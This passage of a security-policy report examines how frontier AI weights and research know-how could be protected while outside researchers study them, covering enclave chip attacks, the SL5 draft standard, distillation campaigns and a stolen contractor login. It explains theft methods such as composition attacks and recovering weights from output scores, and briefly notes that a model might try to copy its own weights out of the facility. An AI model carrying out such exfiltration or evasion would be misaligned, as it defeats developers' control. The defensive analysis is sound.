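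Pour Demain's trial shows that large-scale white-box work in an enclave is practical, but it used GLM-5.1, a model that anyone can download. The Gemini test had secret weights but no access to internals. No developer has yet announced a test that combines secret weights with access to internals, which is what outside interpretability researchers would need. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a design for such tests, says that the enclave technology is ready for use but that the layer of research tools on top still has to be built and tested.

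### Attacks on the chips

In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published several attacks that let a machine's owner access an enclave's secrets with cheap equipment. Battering RAM used a circuit board costing about $50, which the attacker fits between the processor and its memory. TEE.fail worked on the newer type of memory in current servers and cost less than $1,000.

TEE.fail exploits a weakness in how Intel and AMD processors encrypt memory. The same value, written to the same place, always produces the same encrypted data. An attacker who records the memory traffic can't read it directly but can see when a value repeats. The researchers recorded this traffic while an Intel processor signed something, and collected enough repetitions to work out its secret signing key.

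With that key, an attacker can forge the attestation R and make an ordinary, unprotected computer look like a genuine enclave running the agreed program. The developer's key server would find that the hashes match and send that computer the key that decrypts the weights.

An attacker may not need to enter the host's building. If the key server accepts any genuine Intel chip, the attacker can buy a server, extract its attestation key at home and use it to send a forged attestation over the internet. The attacker would also need the encrypted weights, but developers may guard those less carefully because they are encrypted. A host can block this route by accepting attestations only from a list of its own machines, so that an attacker would need access to one of them.

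Intel and AMD replied that their guarantees do not cover attackers with physical access to the memory. AMD said it planned no fix, and Intel advised customers to keep such servers in physically secure places. This is a fair answer for a facility with guards, locked racks and cameras. It is less reassuring for a developer who wants to place weights with a host it doesn't fully trust, because the host's technicians can reach the machines.

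Excluding physical attacks is also hard to reconcile with the industry's own aims. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group quoted by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, aims to make attacks by a machine's owner economically unattractive, but a $1,000 attack device is cheap next to the cost of training a frontier model. RAND expects enclaves to resist physical attacks at SL4 and above, so an enclave whose threat model excludes them doesn't meet that condition by itself.

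The Gemini test used Intel's enclave technology, and the GPT-2 rehearsal used AMD's. Google had physical access to the machines in the Gemini test, so its weights were in no more danger than before. An attack using that access could, however, have exposed AVERI's questions.

According to Unmitigated Risk (2026), a blog by a supporter of enclaves, the list of known flaws grows every year and the systems for checking attestations do not work at scale. The blog still praises the messaging service Signal for using enclaves to hide users' contacts from its own servers. Enclaves make many attacks harder, so a host that already has guards and egress limits gains from adding them, but they are a poor reason to leave out the guards.

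### Results that carry too much

Even a flawless enclave releases whatever result the two sides approved. If they approve a test that exports raw activations, the evaluator receives the activations and anything that can be worked out from them. Attestation doesn't prevent this, because the approved program is running as agreed.

The number of runs needed to move 2 terabytes depends on how much each run may release. At 1 kilobyte per run, enough for a table of scores, it would take two billion runs. At 246 megabytes per run, the size of the activations in the earlier example, it would take about 8,100. An automated performer could do that many in a few weeks, so the host needs to limit the total released as well as the amount per run.

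These checks are harder in a double-blind test, where the answers leave the enclave encrypted so that only the evaluator can read them. The host can count the bytes but can't search them for pieces of the weights. Any check on the content has to be part of the program inside the enclave, and both sides have to agree on it before the test begins. An evaluator who knows the check in advance can design a test that stays just within its limits.

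Pour Demain's design includes controls that restrict and monitor exports. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* similarly proposes a standard set of tools that return useful measurements without revealing the parameters, and a checkpoint that limits what leaves. Its abstract claims only that this bounds the risk of extraction. A developer would probably want to see skilled attackers try to defeat the checkpoint on an open model, where a failure would expose nothing new, before trusting it with a secret one.

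## The Security Level 5 draft standard and RAND's secure data center

Hardware enclaves rely on the host's guards and locked racks to stop physical attacks, but ordinary guards and racks won't stop the most capable states. Nevo wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of a frontier AI system and defend it against such a state's top-priority operations. Two designs from 2026 try to fill this gap. The SL5 Task Force's design allows for research, while RAND's is only for running finished models.

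The SL5 Task Force is a nonprofit effort whose contributors include security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and new chips. The aim is for AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

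The draft adds to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalog of security controls. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) recommended this approach a month earlier, after finding that the most widely used standards were not designed for training AI. For example, a training run regularly saves checkpoints in case of a crash, and each one is a portable copy of the model that those standards do little to protect.

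### The attacker and the isolated network

Thiergart and colleagues assume an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, with years to work, up to $1 billion to spend, and the use of a state's infrastructure. Nobody would spend $1 billion just to avoid the $78 million that RAND cited as the cost of training GPT-4. But the draft is mainly meant for a company close to fully automating its AI research, whose model could be worth far more than it cost to train.

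The company decides which models are capable enough to need this protection. Those models run on a network with no connection to the outside world. The network may join several sites, including data centers in different places and an office in San Francisco. Every link between sites uses at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

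This network contains the Weight Enclaves, where all training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research on a protected model happens. Each Weight Enclave occupies a single facility and cannot connect directly to another, so someone has to carry models between them on encrypted drives, much as OpenAI's representative carried o3 to Los Alamos. This could rule out training one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues mention a speculative workaround, in which each day's updates are carried between the sites on drives.

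Hardware at the edge of each Weight Enclave caps the rate of outgoing data. The cap is supposed to hold even if an intruder has defeated every other control unnoticed. The section on communications protection specifies encryption devices that meet at least Level 3 of the US standard FIPS 140-3, but it gives no number for the cap. Each company has to work out its own from the size of its model and how long a theft should take, and the draft lists the specific thresholds as an open question.

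The cap also depends on the model being much larger than the outputs people need. The draft requires other controls where this is false, as it is for anyone who wants to export large sets of raw activations. Thiergart and colleagues would instead put systems that need a lot of data inside the Weight Enclave, so that only condensed results cross the boundary.

### One experiment, from code to result

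Suppose a performer wants to know whether a model can detect when someone is testing it. The performer plans to run 10,000 prompts, train a linear probe on the activations, and then change those activations to see whether the answers change.

The performer writes the code outside and debugs it on an open model. The code and prompts then go to a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems, where software scans them for content that could attack an AI model. A person reviews anything the software flags. The draft treats jailbreak attempts as malicious code, so a safety researcher who studies jailbreaks would need a reviewer to clear the ones they bring in.

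After this screening, the performer can try the code on a less sensitive model in the wider network. Before the code can run in the Weight Enclave, the host must test it and then sign it cryptographically. The draft prohibits interactive coding there, so the performer can't work as researchers normally do, typing a line and looking at the result before deciding what to type next. Sensitive operations on the weights also need approval from two people, at least one of them from the highest vetting tier.

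When the experiment runs, the AI chips check the signature on every piece of code, down to the small programs that carry out single mathematical operations. Checking each piece separately is not enough, because a performer can copy a matrix one column at a time using only ordinary multiplications, as in the earlier example. Thiergart and colleagues call this kind of theft a composition attack and suggest two defenses. The chip could run operations only in an approved order, or the host could merge many operations into one larger program and verify that program as a whole.

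Both defenses suit ordinary inference, which repeats the same sequence for every token, but are poorly suited to interpretability research, where a new experiment often means a new sequence. The draft lists their feasibility for this research as an open question.

The activations stay in the Weight Enclave, where the signed program trains the probe. Only the probe and some scores leave, which uses almost none of the allowance. The draft suggests saving more of the allowance by removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they cross the boundary. But in this experiment that reasoning may be the best evidence, since the model might mention that it suspects a test, so the performer would have to include a program that searches the reasoning inside the boundary and reports what it finds.

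Suppose the results look odd and the performer finds that the probe was reading the wrong token. The fix may be a single character, but it is new code and needs new tests and a new signature. The draft does not estimate how long these take. If each version took one working day, ten corrections would take two weeks, while a researcher with an interactive session might make them in an afternoon.

As with hardware enclaves, a host could avoid much of this delay by approving a general research tool once. The draft lets people send requests into a Weight Enclave through an API, so performers could change the tool's settings without changing its code. But settings can be hard to distinguish from code. An NNsight intervention graph, for example, is itself a small program. Requiring the host to sign every graph would bring back the delay, while accepting any graph would make composition attacks possible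 again.

A tool with a short list of permitted actions, such as reading a whole layer or training a probe, would probably cover a lot of interpretability work, but it would not help someone inventing a new method. Each added tool also makes it harder to meet the draft's requirement that Weight Enclaves contain only the minimum necessary software.

Results that leave the Weight Enclave are still on the isolated network. The draft details how outside data gets in but sets no procedure for publishing results. This gap matters more to a university team that needs to write a paper than to a company's own staff.

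### Experiments written by AI

The rules are looser in the wider network, where code that has not passed full human review may run on confined machines with limited privileges. Thiergart and colleagues designed this mainly for automated research. A protected model runs in the Weight Enclave and sends out the text of an experiment, which a confined machine carries out. The protected model can also send out only a high-level plan and leave less capable models in the wider network to work out the details, which reduces the data leaving the enclave.

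An AI agent could therefore test a new training method on a small model hundreds of times a day without anyone reading the code, but an experiment on the protected model's internals would have to wait for a signature. The rule applies to all research, but it probably slows safety research more than work on training methods, because researchers can learn a lot about training methods from small models, whereas some dangerous behavior may appear only in the strongest one.

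The gap will widen as AI does more of the work. According to IFP, the think tank that published Nevo's essay, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a July 2026 letter implying that the companies are close to fully automating AI research. If agents proposed 1,000 experiments a day for the Weight Enclave and each took half an hour to review, the host would need more than 60 full-time reviewers. The draft warns that attackers may write code designed to fool AI reviewers, so giving the job to another AI model would be risky.

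Agents could also make isolation easier to work under. A performer could give an agent inside the network a research question and let it revise the experiment on smaller models, so that only the final version needs a signature. Fewer people would then have to enter the facility. But the performer would depend on work they had not seen done, and would need a way to check it.

The standard may not be ready in time for any of this. IST runs the task force, and its project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, says that on the current path, companies will likely automate AI research before they reach SL5.

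### Who may enter, and from where

Every computer on the isolated network, including the terminals people work at, must be in a "Red Zone", a room built to rules adapted from the US intelligence agencies' standard for SCIFs, the sealed rooms where they handle their most sensitive secrets. Red Zones have soundproofing, alarms and, wherever safety codes allow, no windows. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind them. Wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls are forbidden.

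Shielding keeps the computers' stray radio signals from escaping. The racks that process protected models need a second shield that weakens signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power.

Under these rules, a researcher in San Francisco can still run an experiment in a distant data center, but only from another guarded room. A home laptop would be a terminal that nobody can inspect, and it would normally connect over the internet, which the isolated network cannot use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly write that protecting research know-how from highly capable states could require isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work.

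The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modeled on the one for US government clearances, and further requirements increase with the sensitivity level.

| Sensitivity level | Some of the requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
| 3 | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
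| 4 | Interviews with the person and their references; notice of travel |
| 5 | Special rules for custodians of the weights; limits on later employment |

Only people at level 5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Level 5 is meant for custodians of the weights, but the terminals for the wider network are in Red Zones too. An ordinary researcher would therefore need a custodian's vetting or an escort all day, a problem the draft does not resolve. An escorted performer who came for 20 eight-hour days would take up 160 hours of an escort's time.

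The draft does not discuss university researchers, who would find some of these requirements hard to accept. A professor already has another job, and a doctoral student may not want to limit where they can work after graduating.

The task force had practical reasons to invent its own levels. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart said that US clearances take too long for the AI industry and that a very high proportion of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens. A host that used the new levels could admit foreign performers whom a classified network like the one at Los Alamos would exclude. But a private company's checks are weaker than a government's because the company can use only records it may lawfully see.

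### Reading rooms and audit laptops

After the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish made a simpler proposal on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They feared that AI companies would respond to the leaks by giving outside auditors only API access, which they consider too shallow for a good audit. They suggested giving auditors full access to a model inside a SCIF, where visitors would hand over their phones at the door and guards would make sure that nobody carried data in or out.

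A reading room gives researchers more freedom than the SL5 draft does. An auditor there could change an experiment after every result, because security depends on the walls and the searches. In a Weight Enclave, even a fully vetted researcher needs a signature for every change. A reading room is a reasonable defense against someone who might copy the weights to a drive. The draft assumes an attacker who might have recruited the researcher or secretly planted malicious code in the researcher's software, so its stricter rule makes sense.

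Volkov and colleagues also suggested a lighter measure, a stripped-down laptop for audits. It would have no USB port or other outlet for data, and its software would do little except confirm the user's identity and connect to the company's research system. The company could watch for unusual activity and lock the laptop remotely. The user could take data out only through the screen, which is far too slow for copying a large model.

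The laptop would let a performer work from home, but it could not connect to an SL5 network. It also gives weaker protection to information that fits on a screen, such as a training method, because nobody is there to stop the user from photographing it. It could be a good compromise for a model that needs protection only from criminals and careless insiders.

Volkov and colleagues believe that SCIFs could easily be cost-effective in AI hubs and at universities, some of which already have one. The main drawback would be lost productivity, and they left open whether working in a SCIF would lower an auditor's productivity by 20%, by half or by a factor of ten. Location would also matter, as it did with the Census data centers.

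### RAND's data center for finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, presents a design for a facility that would protect trained models at SL5 while people use them. Nobody would train models there. The facility would do much less than the SL5 network, so it could be simpler.

The design divides the facility into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which physically carry data in only one direction. A diode can be an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Users send questions in and get answers out, so the facility needs at least one link each way. An intruder who smuggles malicious code in with a question gets no reply over the same link. The outgoing link can still carry stolen data, so the facility must also control what it sends. RAND proposes communication rules that engineers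 have formally verified, or mathematically proved to work as specified.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides that Comer presented for RAND in March, describes a design exercise in simplifying such a facility. Comer and Young began with a generic data center and removed every step and feature it could do without. The result was a custom-built system with fixed software, no networking and very few people on site. It could run intermittently, and its users had to tolerate delays.

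Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system has limited potential. This conclusion challenges the SL5 draft, which adds controls to a network where people and AI agents still do varied research. Thiergart and colleagues keep the Weight Enclaves simple but compromise on the surrounding network to meet researchers' needs.

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A performer could use one to test a model's answers if it didn't need them quickly. Interpretability researchers could do very little there, because almost every experiment needs new software. A host could include a few measuring tools from the start, but adding another later would mean changing the software, and the facility's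 security depends on keeping it fixed.

RAND says that its facility, which has a narrower purpose, could be built today with proven technology, while the SL5 draft depends partly on chips that nobody sells yet. This is plausible for a system with so few functions. However, RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so nobody has shown that the facility would work at full scale.

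Nevo would have the government first pay for small pilots that run models but do not train them, then use what it learned to build full SL5 data centers. These would cost tens of billions of dollars, hundreds of times the $35 million award for NAIRR's operations center. The government would own the full facilities and run them with private partners, much as it does the national laboratories. Performers might not need a full data center, since most of their experiments use a model that someone else has already trained. A pilot with a signed set of research tools could serve many of them if its designers planned for research from the start.

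### NIST's draft for ordinary AI data centers

NIST published its own draft in July 2026 and took comments until September 25. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes how AI data centers differ from the scientific supercomputers for which NIST already has security guidance. It divides a data center into four zones, for computing, storage, user access and management.

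Guo and Tomlinson's data center is much more open than an SL5 facility. It serves many customers and exchanges data with outside systems. A gateway in the access zone receives each request, and the operator logs requests and answers to catch misuse. They mention that some high-security data centers can limit the rate of incoming and outgoing data. The SL5 draft requires a cap on outgoing data, implemented in hardware.

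NIST's draft is more useful to a shared research host in one respect, because it covers parties who do not fully trust one another. Users want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator must guard against harmful code from users. Performers, a developer and an independent host would have the same concerns, respectively. Guo and Tomlinson recommend using hardware enclaves and checking every request, whatever its source. They also warn that if a chip's memory is not cleared, one user can see data left there by another.

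The SL5 draft standard leaves buildings, staff and supply chains to a companion project, so it covers little about who may enter. It also concludes that AI data centers have no established security standards of their own. The agenda of a July workshop held by NIST (2026) suggests that several are being developed. Thiergart presented the SL5 draft in the same session as a RAND talk on a standard for SL3, and another member of the task force described "AI705", a version of the SCIF rules for AI data centers. A standard for SL3 might help a research host sooner, because universities could meet it more easily.

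### What the SL5 draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough against the attacker they assume, or whether companies need the government's help. They also say that monitoring employees closely may be difficult under the privacy laws of California, where several leading AI companies are based. They have not settled how to screen people who are not US citizens, which will determine whether the sensitivity levels actually open the facility to foreign performers.

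Screening incoming data is an unsolved research problem. The best available methods do not reliably catch malicious content from a sophisticated attacker, so the staging area may delay honest performers without stopping a state attacker. Thiergart and colleagues require companies to invest in better methods but can't promise that the investment will produce them.

They are also unsure whether any long-distance link is safe from such an attacker, even with several encryption devices in a row. They raise this doubt about the links between Weight Enclaves, which must be safe for companies to train one model at several sites. But the remote offices depend on similar links, and if those were unsafe too, researchers would have to travel to the data center.

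Another obstacle is that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor for some of their protection, and Nvidia's security guarantees exclude physical attacks. Manufacturers need years of notice to change this because they have to build the features into the silicon. The draft also leaves open whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building, which could greatly change a host's costs.

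Thiergart and colleagues also recognize that a model might try to move its own weights out of the facility. They leave specific measures against this to later versions because many of the defenses against states would also help.

The draft also lets a company's own security chief or site manager certify its Red Zones. Thiergart and colleagues question whether this gives much assurance compared with a government inspection. Self-certification would be especially weak for a shared research facility, where a developer would be entrusting its weights to a host whose own staff had certified its security.

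## What still leaks through remote access: distillation, credentials and research know-how

A host could meet every requirement in the SL5 draft and still lose much of what makes a model valuable. A rival can train an imitation on the model's answers, an intruder can use the model through someone else's login, and a researcher can leave knowing a training method. None of them needs the weights file, so an egress limit designed to protect it does much less to stop them.

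### Copying a model from its answers

AI companies routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The large model is called the teacher and the small one the student. Distillation also works on someone else's model if the student's developers can collect enough of its answers.

In February 2026 three American companies disclosed that others were distilling their models. OpenAI told a House committee that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google described a case involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, Lawfare reports. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its answer) with Claude. They mostly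 wanted Claude's skill at coding, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run networks of false accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. The average account in these campaigns sent only about 670 prompts, which would not look odd on its own. The campaigns stood out because many accounts sent variations of the same prompt. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and timing, and Anthropic used details of the requests to trace them to specific researchers at the company. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

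The copying continued after the disclosure. In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's AI laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September Anthropic had counted far more, and its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five.

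| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Rough average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

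Banning accounts is a weak defense against a company that can easily get more. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

### How close the copies come

The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies and called distillation the core of those companies' strategy. Some of their dates conflict with the models' release dates. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and R1 came out early that year. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later versions.

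*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes an expert, Tian Feng, who sees the accusations as an attempt to hold back China's technology. Tian also says, correctly, that the whole AI industry uses distillation, but this doesn't answer the charge of using fraudulent accounts. He used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic added to its list in September.

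Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April that those who distill American models cannot replicate everything the models do but can sell something similar for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also argued the copies' abilities may not last as American companies get better at blocking distillation.

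A distilled copy is likely to be incomplete, because a student model learns only from the questions somebody thought to ask, and a smaller network may be unable to learn everything the teacher can do. Measuring how much the copied answers helped would require training the same model with and without them. Anthropic couldn't do this with its competitors' models, but in its own distillation experiments it found that fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected could bring significant gains in skills such as coding. It also found that a student could pick up dangerous abilities in biology or hacking from exchanges that contained little about either subject. The teacher's safeguards did not carry over, so a student can be more dangerous than its teacher even if it is less capable.

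The developer can't take back an imitation, just as Meta couldn't take back LLaMA. The three agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If they are right, some of that closed model's capabilities are now in a file anyone can download.

### What research access adds

A customer normally sees only the tokens the model chose, but a performer with grey-box access may also see how the model scored the alternatives. A student model trained on those scores learns more from each answer than one trained on the text alone. Developers who also have the original model's activations can train the student to imitate some of the original's intermediate computations.

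The model's written reasoning is especially useful to people trying to copy the model because it shows how to reach an answer. Anthropic now has Claude summarize its reasoning for customers, which makes collected answers less useful for training. However, researchers who study whether a model's reasoning is honest need the original text, so a research host would have to give them the text that Anthropic withholds from customers.

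An interface can also reveal some of the weights themselves. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. In the last step of its computation, a language model multiplies a list of h internal numbers, x, by a matrix W to get a score for every possible next token:

z = Wx.

The list z may have 100,000 entries, but it can vary in only h independent directions because it is computed from the h numbers in x. Someone who collects enough score lists can count those directions to find h, and can work out W except for an unknown change of coordinates. Carlini and colleagues did this for two small OpenAI models for less than $20, and estimated that recovering the same matrix from GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000.

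OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. OpenAI, for example, stopped customers from combining a feature that adjusts tokens' scores with one that reports their probabilities. Such security fixes can limit researchers, since output probabilities were among the features that Bucknall and Trager wanted in a research API.

The attack recovers only a small part of a large model. If h is 12,288 and there are 128,000 possible tokens, W has about 1.6 billion numbers, or 0.16% of a trillion-parameter model. The result matters more as a warning to hosts, because the companies had not meant to reveal any weights, and a performer with white-box access sees much more than a list of scores. Hurel and colleagues likewise rate reading a model's internals among the greatest theft risks.

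Keeping the scores and activations inside the facility helps, but it doesn't solve the problem if performers can also train their own tools there, because one of those tools could be a student model. A student with a billion parameters, compressed to four bits each, takes up half a gigabyte. A performer could take it out in a month under the 17-megabyte daily allowance from the earlier example. The host therefore needs to know what each exported file is for, as well as its size.

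### Limits and monitoring

An egress limit does much less against distillation than against theft of the weights, because text takes up so little space. If answers average 1,000 tokens at four bytes each, the 16 million exchanges from February come to 64 gigabytes, about 3% of a 2-terabyte weights file. A performer limited to 17 megabytes a day would need about ten years to take out that much, but only 35 days to take out DeepSeek's share of about 150,000 exchanges.

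A limit on the number of prompts would be more precise, and it should work better on performers than on customers. A host with 300 named researchers can tell which accounts belong together more easily than a company that sells access to millions of people. A banned researcher could open a new account under a false identity only if the vetting failed. To collect 16 million exchanges, the 300 researchers would have to send an average of about 53,000 prompts each.

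Honest research can look like distillation. To detect distillation, Anthropic looks for large numbers of repetitive prompts aimed at a narrow set of skills. A safety test with 10,000 versions of the same question fits that description, and so does a study that asks a model to write out its reasoning. A host that used the same detection software on performers would probably get many false alarms. It could instead compare what a team does with what the team proposed. If a team approved to study deception submitted a hundred thousand coding problems, the host would have good reason to call and ask about them.

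Vetting has to verify that applicants are researchers, because that claim is easy to fake. Anthropic reports that people who set up fraudulent accounts most often did so through educational accounts, security research programs and startups.

Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not on general sale. This is some evidence that a model is easier to protect when only a small group of known users can access it, but distillers may have targeted other models because they were easier to reach.

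The three agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers so that models trained on them learn less. This may make sense for commercial traffic, but it would be a bad defense in a research facility, because a team wrongly suspected of distillation could publish false findings about the model without knowing that its answers had been altered. If a host suspects a team, it should suspend the account and tell the team why.

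### A contractor's login

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a limited release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Members of a private online forum gained access to the model the same day. One of them worked for a contractor and had valid credentials, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg story. Leaked know-how made the login more useful. Fortune (2026) reports that the group guessed where to find the model from information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup.

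The group kept using the model regularly, though reportedly not for hacking. Anthropic said there was no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's environment or affected its own systems. This is probably the API key incident described in Anthropic's August risk report, since both accounts involve contractors and the same model and month.

The forum members were able to use a restricted model and keep any answers they saved, but they did not get a copy that would keep working after Anthropic cut them off. Under a limit of 17 megabytes a day, an intruder with two weeks of access could take out about 60 million tokens. That is a lot of text, but only about 0.01% of the size of a 2-terabyte weights file.

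Temporary access can still do serious harm. Anthropic describes criminals who stole AI API keys from a company's software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. A performer's login could be more dangerous than a customer's because it may open a version of the model without safeguards.

Neither theft of access is known to have led to theft of the weights. This is consistent with the earlier assumption that one stolen login in twenty leads to such a theft, but it is also consistent with a rate of one in five or one in a thousand.

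Expiring accounts limit how long an intruder can use a stolen login unnoticed. If a host gave performers the one-year permission that N3C uses, a stolen login could work for months after the team had finished its experiments. Opening accounts only for scheduled experiments would shorten that period, but would require some paperwork whenever an experiment overran. Requiring physical security keys and approved laptops would stop most people who have only a password.

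These measures are less effective when a legitimate user shares their access. The host then has to notice use at odd hours or for unrelated work. Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating "a report" of unauthorized access, which suggests that it heard about the forum from outside the company. Monitoring is easier with few users, but someone still has to check the logs.

### Know-how that fits into a conversation

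Algorithmic insights include ways to arrange a network, clean training data or train a finished model to reason. For language models from 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. A rival who obtained a year's worth of them could reach the same result with roughly a third of the computing power.

Unlike stolen weights, which are useful immediately, a stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. But it can improve every model they train afterwards, and it may take very little information to convey. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that someone could learn the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by overhearing a phone call.

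One study lists 44 ways to obtain research know-how. Most could also be used to obtain model weights, but six are new, including drawing secrets out of people in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and hiring former employees. The 20 experts consulted for the study worried most about people. They also judged several routes feasible even for amateurs, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The ratings come from a small group, but they are consistent with the cases in which LLaMA and Mistral's model leaked and people gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview.

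Know-how also spreads through code, shared documents and scientific papers. An AI assistant with access to a whole codebase may show one team's method to another without anyone intending it. RAND's benchmark for protecting know-how has five levels, meant to defend against the same attackers as SL1 to SL5.

| Level | Some of what it adds to protect know-how |
|---|---|
| 1 | Intrusion detection; private AI systems for internal tests |
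| 2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Formal compartments; no personal devices; monitoring of staff behavior |
| 4 | Review of publications; remote work only from approved fixed locations |
| 5 | No remote work on the protected methods; nobody working in two top compartments |

Level 5 rules out remote access for anyone who handles the protected methods, and a university would find level 4 hard to accept. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an organization can choose different levels for its weights and its know-how. A research host could protect the weights at level 4 and the know-how at level 2, provided the developer kept its most valuable methods out of the facility.

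### More researchers, more conversations

Bringing many performers to one model reduces the number of copies of the weights but increases the number of people who know something about the model. They may learn its architecture, its weaknesses and the methods other teams have developed to study it. Even a good interface can't stop them from repeating what they know.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that fifty performers have four members each, and that each person has a 0.5% chance per year of revealing a particular secret. If all 200 people know it, the chance that at least one reveals it in a year is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. If only ten people know it, the chance falls to about 5%. The facility may still have as many leaks overall, but each one reveals less.

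This is the argument for separating projects. A team that studies one layer of a model doesn't need to see the training code or another team's notes. Most interpretability work on a finished model can probably be done without the details of how the developer trained it.

But separation also hinders research. Bucknall and Trager found in interviews that researchers who lack background information about a model can misread its behavior. Separated teams may also repeat each other's failed experiments, and they can't easily check each other's results. Experts in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study agreed that compartments were essential for protecting know-how, but disagreed about whether the stricter measures were worth the lost productivity and collaboration.

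### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding stole thousands of pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

In August the judge threw out part of the verdict, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The theft convictions stood, but the judge acquitted Ding of espionage. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, which was not enough to prove deliberate collusion with the Chinese government.

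On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing the conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

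An egress limit would hardly have slowed a theft of this kind. If a page of text takes up 3 kilobytes, 5,000 pages come to 15 megabytes, less than one performer's daily allowance in the earlier example. If even a disorganized employee can take that much, a host can't assume that stealing its methods requires a sophisticated spy.

The sentence is also well short of the five years someone can get for breaking the Census Bureau's oath. It may deter a professor with a career to protect, but probably not someone who expects to start a company abroad. Prosecution also can't undo the leak once a rival has learned the method.

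Some thieves may get research know-how from conversations rather than documents. Prosecutors have accused a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, and a court ordered the engineer to stay in custody, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. The accusation remains unproven. A facility could forbid recording devices, as the SL5 draft does in its Red Zones, but it has little control over what performers say after they go home.

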